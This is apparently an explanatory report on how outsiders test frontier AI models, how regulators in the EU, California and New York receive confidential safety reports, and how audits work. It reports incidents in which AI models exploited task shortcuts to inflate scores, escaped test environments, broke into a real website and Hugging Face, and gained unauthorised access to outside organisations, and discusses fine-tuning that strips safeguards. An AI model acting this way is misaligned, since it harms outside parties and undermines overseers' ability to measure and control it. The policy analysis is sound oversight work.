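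### What deeper access adds

Safeguards make it hard for testers to find out how dangerous a model could be. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and usually add separate filters that block dangerous questions or answers. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the information or its safeguards blocked the answer. The developer can settle this by switching off the filters and providing a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request. The developer can also let the tester read the model's written reasoning, which often shows whether the model could have answered. But a helpful-only version would also help a malicious tester, or a thief with the tester's password, to plan an attack.

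Testers need fewer queries if they can see the model's output probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text and then picking one. Suppose the triage assistant must choose among five levels of urgency, and for one heart attack patient it gives "not urgent" a probability of 0.4%. A tester who can see the probabilities learns this from one query, while a tester who sees only the answers would need to repeat the query about 750 times to be 95% sure of seeing the mistake at least once. The method works best for short answers, because a long harmful answer can take many forms, each very improbable. Researchers have also used these probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's size and architecture, which vendors may want to keep secret.

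Fine-tuning means training a model further on one's own examples. It lets a tester check whether a model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the ability to fulfil them, and how easily someone could bring that ability back. Fine-tuning tests would also be useful for ordinary products, since a vendor that fine-tunes a rented model on conversations between nurses and patients may weaken its safeguards without noticing. The training examples that undo a safeguard are useful to attackers, so the tester has to store them securely. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model as the riskiest type of access overall, partly because an intruder could plant a hidden fault. A developer can limit that risk by letting the tester change only a separate copy that no customer uses.

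With white-box access, a tester can follow the model's internal activity as it processes a question and calculate how small changes inside the model would alter the answer. The tester can then search for weak spots directly instead of guessing which questions might expose them. This can reveal a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger and that ordinary queries would find only by luck. White-box access also puts the weights, the developer's most valuable secret, at risk. A tester who can read them might copy them, and one who sees only the internal activity might reconstruct some of them. Most evidence that white-box access is useful comes from models whose weights are public. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried it on a closed model.

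Testers can learn things from a developer's documents that testing can't reveal, such as what subjects the training data covered, which instructions and tools the finished product uses, how the safety filters work, and what the developer's own tests found. With a full list of those tests, they could also see which ones are missing from the system card. So far, testers have sometimes received much less. OpenAI assured METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was useful, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

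Documents about a model can be as sensitive as the model itself. Hurel and colleagues judge that details of the training data and methods are what a competitor would need to build a similar model. Internal test results can show attackers where the defences are weak.

### The access standards in the EU's code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, and its code of practice offers them a voluntary way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* was written on the assumption that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter covers very large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

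A company that signs the code agrees to have qualified outsiders test its model for these risks, with two exceptions. It can skip the outside test if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched early and found no qualified tester, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

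Under the code, testers must receive adequate access to the model, which may include its internal activity, its output probabilities and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also get relevant documents, computing power and engineering help. The code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most tests. In return, testers must have their own security procedures and agree to protect confidential information.

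"Adequate" and "appropriate" leave a lot open. The code refers to three standards of practice, and Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Access to the model | Queries, with and without safeguards, and written reasoning | Also output probabilities and fine-tuning | Also full internal activity |
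| Documents | Topics in the training data, the product's instructions, how well its filters work, and brief statements about internal tests | Also detailed methods of internal tests | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in capability | A model whose release depends on the result |

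Even the first level goes well beyond what a customer gets. The researchers think the leading developers could provide the second today, because the remaining security risks are small and existing safeguards can handle them. They based the levels partly on public information about what companies already provide, and acknowledge that others may interpret the code differently. The European Commission has not adopted their scheme.

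"Best practice" means roughly what developers already accept as the best way to assess and reduce these risks, so the standard stays low if they all give testers little. The figure of 20 business days is more useful to a tester in a negotiation because it does not depend on what other companies do.

A developer could follow the code perfectly and still sell a model that misses heart attacks or is otherwise poor at triage, since ordinary medical error is not one of the large-scale risks the code lists. The triage hospital can benefit indirectly, however, because a developer that has set up secure access for one group of testers can offer it to others more cheaply.

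### Ways to protect secrets during a test

The oldest method is for the tester to work at the developer's office, on its machines and under supervision, and take nothing away. Inspectors in other industries routinely accept similar conditions, and EMA could have offered something like it to Gøtzsche and Jørgensen when the Ombudsman suggested that they read the trial reports privately. This arrangement protects the developer well, but it requires travel and staff time, and the developer can watch everything the tester does.

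Remote access is cheaper. The tester logs in to an environment where the model runs, and the developer decides which functions to switch on, records each session and blocks downloads. The main weak points are stolen passwords and forgotten accounts. Hurel and colleagues mostly recommend ordinary computer security measures, such as a second login factor and accounts that expire automatically when the test ends.

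Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) that testers need privacy too, because without it their independence and results are hard to trust fully. A developer that can read the test questions, for instance, could train its next model on them, and the test would lose its value. The European Commission's code therefore forbids developers to store or analyse what testers send and receive unless they have express permission. OpenAI says it has offered "zero-data retention" to testers who needed it, meaning it keeps no record of their queries, but testers still have to trust the company to keep that promise.

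A secure enclave can reduce how much the developer and the tester need to trust each other. It is a sealed-off part of a computer chip that runs only a program both parties have approved, and it can prove to each of them which program it is running. The developer loads the model, the tester loads the questions, and only the agreed results come out, so neither sees what the other put in. But the technology is still cumbersome, according to Charnock and colleagues. For instance, all the parties have to be online at the same time. Privacy tools of this kind also need to handle very large computations more efficiently before testers can rely on them at scale.

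The developer can also run the tests itself and show outsiders the results. OpenAI did a version of this in 2025, before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, OpenAI, 2025). Anyone would be able to fine-tune these models, so OpenAI fine-tuned them as a malicious user might and measured how much they could then help with biological and cyber threats. Few organisations outside the big AI companies have the equipment for such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

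That record makes the review more credible than a bare statement that experts were consulted. But the reviewers could not repeat the experiment, so they had to trust that OpenAI had run it as described.

Cryptography could one day close that gap. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a particular model produced a particular test score without revealing the model. A hospital could then check that the score in a vendor's brochure came from the model it is buying. The proof would show only that the score was calculated correctly, not that the test was well designed. Such proofs also require far too much computation for routine use on the largest models.

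### What testers received in 2025 and 2026

Government institutes appear to have had some of the deepest access. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several versions of their safety filters and details of how they worked and their known weaknesses. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the two institutes with concrete improvements to the company's systems. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a tester who knows how a filter works can look directly for what it misses.

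Private evaluators get access by agreement with each developer. In 2025, OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5's ability to work alone, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. Testers could use early versions of the model and see some of the company's own results. Biology and cybersecurity testers tried it with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read its reasoning. METR and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, have used OpenAI models' reasoning in their evaluations ever since.

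Outside testers have had little time with models before release. The European code suggests four working weeks, but Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading company that had allowed more than 20 business days.

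A few extra days matter because testers who run out of time after the automated scoring may publish a figure that is too high. METR, for example, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a person would need for it, before a model becomes unreliable. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. People then reviewed the model's work and found that it had completed some of the tasks by exploiting shortcuts. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

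Developers have a reason to keep tests short besides wanting to release on schedule. They continue changing a model until shortly before release, so a tester who starts four weeks early may get results for a version that nobody will use.

A vendor's contract can restrict what testers publish. In November 2025, OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with testers. Under one contract, testers may use their work in academic and other non-commercial publications only if OpenAI has approved the text in writing. The contract also treats as confidential the output of any unreleased model, whatever the testers produced with it, and the contract's own terms. Another excerpt lets researchers publish without approval if their results come from models already on general release.

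OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular have all published reports after such a check. It offers to pay all its testers, whatever they find, though some decline. These terms are reasonable for protecting a product before launch, but they amount to a veto, and readers cannot tell what OpenAI removed or whether it blocked other reports. The definition of an unreleased model also covers individual versions. A helpful-only version never goes on sale, so results from it could stay confidential long after the public version is released.

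The European code is stricter about testing after release. A developer that signs it promises to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, the model's reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier safe one. The developer cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them, except in rare cases, such as when publication would make the risk materially worse. It also promises not to retaliate against testers who follow the rules.

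A developer could accept a similar deadline for tests before release, counted from the launch date. EMA's way of handling redactions would also help, provided the published report showed where the cuts were. A large buyer could make this a condition of relying on an outside test. A small buyer can at least ask the vendor which version the testers used, with which safeguards and for how long, and whether the developer cut anything from their report.

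Most of this testing currently depends on the developer's goodwill. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a company's expertise "where appropriate", but the developer usually decides when an assessment is appropriate.

### The security case for limits

Developers give several reasons for restricting access. A tester might steal the model or leak its design. One who works for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas between them. Details of a successful attack could reach people who want to use it. Providing secure access also takes time from staff who are busy with the next release.

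Hurel and colleagues give the most detailed account of these risks. Their work, which Google supported, draws on workshops and interviews with 39 experts. They concede that some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of their real examples do not involve outside testing. In one, a Google employee was charged with stealing trade secrets, and in another, criminals stole login tokens from a sales chatbot. The LLaMA leak did involve outside researchers, but Meta had given them the model itself, which structured access is designed to avoid. Hurel and colleagues conclude that developers should match protections to the kind of access, and they do not recommend a blanket restriction.

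A different danger is that a model may go beyond a test's intended limits. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that this had happened in two outside tests of its models' hacking ability, both with reduced safeguards.

AISI ran one of the tests on simulated computer networks. It gave the models internet access so that they could fetch tools as a real attacker would, but did not tell them explicitly how they could use it. In 19 cases, models acted outside the scope of the test, and some of these cases involved real accounts and services on the internet. Two of the 19 involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. The test began on 25 July. AISI discovered the problem on 28 July and contained it within about an hour.

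Irregular meant to keep its test offline, but a configuration error connected it to the internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

In OpenAI's account, neither incident exposed the company's secrets. The risk was to people outside the test and came from how the testers had set up their own systems. Isolation from the internet, close monitoring and clear rules for stopping a test might have helped, but non-disclosure agreements and restrictions on documents would not have. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of such tests and how it decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

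Three days later OpenAI announced stricter rules for Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that early tests could not rule out that Astra would be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI moved work on the model into isolated environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and paused internal projects that did not yet meet the new requirements. Government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" would test the model, and OpenAI would recommend security controls for the outside testers who ran riskier evaluations.

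Such precautions are justified for a model that can attack real systems, but they will probably reduce the number of testers. A university group or small non-profit may know exactly what to look for and still be unable to afford an isolated, constantly monitored laboratory. Public money for shared facilities would help, as would letting smaller groups work inside a government institute's environment. Such strict limits are much harder to justify for testing whether a triage assistant understands "no chest pain". That test needs no helpful-only version and no internet access, and a vendor that refuses it on security grounds should have to explain what the test would expose to theft.

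## Reports given to regulators in confidence

Developers can refuse to let outsiders test their models, but the European Union, California and New York have each passed a law requiring developers of the most capable AI models to report on their models' safety. Broadly, all three laws require the developer to publish a general account and give an authority a fuller one, which the authority must keep mostly confidential. Buyers such as hospitals and cities cannot read the fuller reports, so they depend on the authority to understand and act on them.

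### What the EU makes developers write down

The EU's AI Act sorts information about a general-purpose model, such as the language model inside the triage assistant, by who may read it. As Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, put it, sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality. The developer owes four things:

- technical documentation, for authorities that request it
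- information for firms that build the model into their own products
- a policy for complying with copyright law
- a public summary of the training content

The technical documentation is the fullest of these. It covers how the developer trained the model, why it made its main design choices, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy training took. The transparency chapter of the code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, commits signatories to keeping this documentation up to date and giving it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

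Annex XII of the Act entitles the triage vendor to a shorter list: the model's intended tasks, architecture and size, licence terms, maximum input length, and the type of data the developer used. Developers of the most advanced models must also describe their evaluations and the results, but under Annex XI only the authorities are entitled to this information. The vendor therefore has no clear right to the test results, even though it has to decide whether the model can sort emergency patients.

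A firm that builds on another developer's model can argue that it needs test results, because the EU AI Act requires the developer to give such firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, which is difficult without them. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the developer should normally answer a request for further necessary information within 14 days. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also opened a channel through which these firms can report problems. A hospital's contract could require its vendor to use these rights and pass on the answers.

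### A safety report for each advanced model

A developer that has signed the code must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts one of the most advanced models on the market (BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the developer to describe the model and how it tested for and reduced large-scale risks, and to attach any available reports from outside evaluators. The developer must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that judgment would no longer hold. The report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

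This kind of report is closer to a clinical study report than a system card is, because the developer does not choose the headings and the reader sees some of the raw material. That material is sampled at random, so the developer can't pick only flattering examples. Five samples from a test are enough to show what kind of test it was, but not to confirm a score. If all five answers are harmless, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

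A signatory publishes only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the large-scale risks. It may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. EMA's policy on trial reports, by contrast, is to publish the whole report by default.

Signatories must also report serious incidents. A first report is due within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as to someone's health. If the language model contributed to a patient's death in the emergency department, the ten-day limit could apply. But the developer would probably learn of the death only from the hospital or the vendor.

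Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show the AI Office how it does so.

### What the AI Office may pass on

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. It refers to the exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive, one of which protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Regulators can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to keep it confidential, but the article gives buyers no comparable access.

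Recital 167 of the Act justifies confidentiality as a basis for trustful and constructive cooperation. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls the result lopsided, because regulators must show that something is "strictly necessary" while a company can often obstruct access merely by asserting that information is confidential. This criticism is partly wrong. "Strictly necessary" limits what an authority may request, and a company that withholds requested information from the AI Office, or sends misleading answers, risks a fine. The criticism is more convincing about what happens after the information is handed over, since the Act's confidentiality article gives outsiders no procedure for challenging a claim of secrecy.

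The EU regulation on access to documents might also help. It eventually opened EMA's files, and it applies to the AI Office because the Office is part of the Commission. Someone could request a model report and, if refused, complain to the Ombudsman or sue. The 2020 drug judgments would be of limited use, because they allow an EU body to presume that a whole category of documents is confidential. The requester would also face arguments about public security, which hardly arose in the dispute over diet pills. Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need them, so a researcher who asks years later may find that the file has been deleted.

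### The rules for hospital software come later

The documents described so far are about models. The hospital would learn more about the assistant itself under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which require instructions for use that state the system's accuracy, known limits and the human oversight it needs. The rules also let national authorities inspect the technical documentation and, if other ways of checking are exhausted or insufficient, the source code.

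These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Until then, a European hospital that wants the accuracy figures has to get them through its contract or other laws, such as those on medical devices.

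### California's published frameworks and private summaries

In the United States, the main duties come from the states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that regularly underestimates chest pain could do great harm across many separate incidents without meeting this definition.

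A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information is enough.

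The company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full text for five years. No official approves the redactions in advance, unlike at the EMA, but the state could check them later against the full text.

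Large developers also file reports that never become public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries may cover models that no customer has seen. Companies file them through a Cal OES portal, and the law restricts access to staff with a specific need to know.

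Developers also have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Nobody can get the incident reports or the internal-use summaries through a public records request. The state may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) noted that even these recipients may get redacted versions.

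SB 53 does help buyers in one way, by banning developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, so a customer cannot sue over a false statement. Still, a published framework is more credible when the company could be penalized for lying about it.

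### New York adds a register and a fee

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and release reports as identical in the two states.

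| | EU, for signatories of the code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Confidential reports go to | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| The public gets | A summary, where the risks make it necessary | Framework and release reports, with redactions | The same as in California |
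| First report of an incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $300 million in penalties in the EU, while California's maximum for one violation is less than that developer earns in an hour. The American laws probably rely more on a company's fear of bad publicity, which is weaker when the violation concerns a report that nobody outside the government can read.

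New York's main addition is its supervisor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the Department of Financial Services receives broad powers to make and enforce rules. According to Davis Polk, a new office within the department can enforce some of the duties, and the state's attorney general can enforce others. Large developers will have to register. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* says the bill bars a company from developing, deploying or running a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the office's costs.

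Registration looks a little like the licence that gave EMA its power over drug companies, but a company registers by naming its owners and contacts and paying a fee, without having to show that its model is safe. The fee may matter more, because an office that charges the companies it supervises is less likely than EMA was to run short of staff to handle their reports.

### Who decides what is secret

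All of these laws protect trade secrets, so their effect depends largely on how an authority checks trade secret claims. Two courts have given very different answers on how to do this.

The American case began when a South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, asked the US Department of Agriculture how much each grocery shop in the country took in food stamps every year. The department refused because the federal freedom of information law exempts confidential commercial information. For decades, courts had applied that exemption only if release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. A trial judge found that the harm would not be substantial and ordered release. The department accepted the ruling, but a grocery trade group appealed.

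In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped the harm test by six votes to three and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it with an assurance of privacy. The majority left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Breyer, writing for the other three, would have kept a requirement of genuine commercial harm, because otherwise a company could keep almost anything from the public by treating it as private. A 2016 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act tells agencies to withhold information only if they foresee harm from release. That may restore part of the old test, but lower courts have disagreed about how much.

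In the European case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check had found that CK could not afford it. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet Austria had produced the rating, as EU data protection law allows, and the firm invoked trade secrecy.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that a customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied. Disclosing the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. If the firm thinks that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the firm's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. A country may not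 make a rule that trade secrets normally take precedence.

Under *Argus Leader*, a vendor mainly has to prove how it has treated the information. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, someone independent reads the information and considers what would happen if the other side saw it. The second test takes more work and is much harder to pass with a bare assertion. A similar test made a big difference when EMA applied it to drug companies' redactions.

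Neither ruling gives the triage hospital a right to its vendor's test results. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* protects individuals about whom a computer has made a decision, and in the emergency department a nurse decides. A patient might still have a case if nurses nearly always follow the assistant, because the same court held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision when a lender relies on it heavily. But a buyer can borrow the procedure. Its contract could require disputed documents to go to an expert, accepted by both sides, who decides what the buyer may see.

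US federal agencies can now request documentation from vendors under GSA's clause. Under *Argus Leader*, if an agency promises to keep the documents private, journalists and other buyers will probably never get them. The Justice Department advised agencies after the ruling that information generally loses its protection if the government indicated, when it received the information, that it would publish it. An agency could therefore announce in its call for bids which test results it intends to publish. Vendors could decline to bid, but those that did bid could not easily claim later that they had expected secrecy.

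### When an authority has to ask

Routine reports contain what the law's drafters thought to require. After something unexpected, an authority has to demand more.

The AI Office has been able to do this under threat of a fine since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about safety for developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, says supervision had been very cooperative until then. More than 30 companies received a request, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, but the Commission did not publish the full list.

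That summer an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office asked both companies about these incidents after it found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

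*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. Huxiu explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the OpenAI model was still in internal testing. At least for models that later go on sale, the Commission can reply that its guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run. If the narrow reading won, the AI Office could not insist on documents about models that a company keeps to itself, however dangerous they are. California's quarterly summaries were designed to cover such models, but they go to the state government rather than the EU.

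The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate AI companies without an AI-specific law because it has authority over unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena that an agency can issue before it has decided whether to sue. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency also planned to question senior executives and to send demands to other AI organisations. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but would say nothing more about the investigation (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively"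 (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

The marketing materials may be the most important item for buyers. The FTC can compare them with the company's own records, as the Texas attorney general did with Pieces. A hospital can't make that comparison because it doesn't have those records. A company that objects can ask the FTC to narrow a demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to persuade a federal court to enforce the demand, which makes the process slow.

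The FTC also keeps the information it collects confidential. Federal law exempts this information from freedom of information requests, although the agency can share it with Congress and, under certain conditions, with other law enforcers. Unless the FTC sues or agrees to a public settlement, buyers will not see any of it, and if it does, they will see only the parts that support the case.

### What regulators have done so far

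By September the Commission was openly discussing its strongest powers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The requests for information show that the AI Office read the documents it had and wanted better ones. Outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether the replies satisfied the office, or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

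California said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is unsurprising given how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, and property damage generally counts only above $1 billion. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke deception. New York's law uses much the same words, as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so a similar hack next year might not be reportable there either.

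Both the industry and the state now want changes. In August, OpenAI called for an amendment to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, the Governor of California proposed wider incident reporting, independent oversight and a power to order an emergency shutdown. His announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cited dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and attacked outside platforms. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice, also recommends that the state make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

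There may soon be a federal reporting channel as well. Curi reports that a new task force co-led by the FTC's chair announced in October that AI companies must report incidents immediately. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least about as strict, even if the federal reports never go to California. This would reduce companies' paperwork, but the state could stop learning about incidents.

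From January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report must be anonymised and aggregated, without revealing trade secrets. Most of the law applies to only a few large companies, so Cal OES may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep readers from guessing which company was involved. A hospital could learn from the report that a type of failure happens, but probably not whether it happened in the model it uses.

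### Is the secrecy worth it?

The security argument for confidentiality is strong. A useful report on a model's safeguards describes how to get past them, and a company may need weeks to fix a weakness it has just disclosed. The California Legislature gave this as its reason for the public records exemption, finding that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The argument applies best to recent and technical details, but it does not justify keeping secret the number of incidents at a named company or a weakness that the company fixed two years ago.

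Supporters also expect confidential reports to be franker. Vendors' fear that competitors would read their FactSheets supports this. However, drug companies kept submitting full trial reports after EMA started to publish them, because they could not get a licence otherwise. Fear of losing the market can therefore keep reports complete even when they will be published. But a drug company has to run the trials and record the results in a prescribed form, while an AI developer has more freedom over which tests to run and how much to write down, and might investigate less if it expected publication. Nobody has yet measured whether confidential AI reports are franker than public ones, and few people are able to compare them.

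Much of the harm from this confidentiality falls on buyers. The FDA's doubts about Tamiflu did not stop another part of the government from stockpiling it. Similarly, an AI regulator could read about a serious weakness, discuss it privately with the developer and consider the matter closed while hospitals go on using the model. GSA's clause would help federal agencies by requiring notice after a harmful change, but the laws described here create no general duty to warn customers about what the regulator has read.

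Secrecy also protects the regulator from criticism. EMA staff's private doubts about the Humira redactions came to light because the Ombudsman could read the agency's internal emails. She could open a similar inquiry into the AI Office. California may send incident reports to its legislators, but it doesn't have to. Few people can assess such reports, and they change employers. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined Cal OES, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a young field, but they are a good reason to have someone outside the field's main employers check the regulator's work.

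Delaying publication would meet many of the objections on both sides. An AI regulator could require a release schedule with each confidential report, like the one the Ombudsman proposed for drug companies, so that the description of a flaw becomes public some months after the developer has fixed it.

Buyers need not wait for that, because Article 78 and California's exemption restrict what the authorities may disclose, not whether a developer may show its own report to a customer. A large hospital group could ask, under a non-disclosure agreement, for the parts of the EU model report that cover the version it is buying and for a list of incidents the developer has reported about that version. The developer has already taken the risk of showing these documents to a regulator, and since they exist, it could not claim that preparing the evidence was too much work. The triage hospital would have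 to send its request through its vendor and might well be refused.

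## Third-party audits

A buyer who may not read a developer's confidential reports can still rely on an auditor who has examined the firm's private records.

Suppose the triage vendor promises hospitals that it retests the assistant before every update and holds back any update that catches fewer than 95% of true emergencies. A hospital can measure the current version by running 3,000 old cases, but it can't tell whether the vendor will keep its promise for the next ten versions. An auditor could check the vendor's record by picking several past updates from the release log, finding the test results for each, comparing the dates, and asking the engineers what happened when an update fell short. Without seeing the test cases or the code, the hospitals would then learn whether the vendor had followed its rule or had, for example, skipped the test twice.

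The auditor in this example judges the vendor against a stated criterion, the 95% rule. If vendors write their own criteria, one that chose 70% could pass the same audit with a much worse product. Financial auditors largely avoid this problem because they compare a company's accounts with published rules that the company did not write. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes "criterion audits" of AI modeled on financial audits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a developer's specific claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

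### Four levels of assurance

People often expect more from an audit than the auditor has promised. In finance, much of the public believes a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors see their task as more limited. To prevent the same misunderstanding about AI audits, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels and want every audit report to state which level the audit reached.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
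|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through queries, with and without filters; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself |
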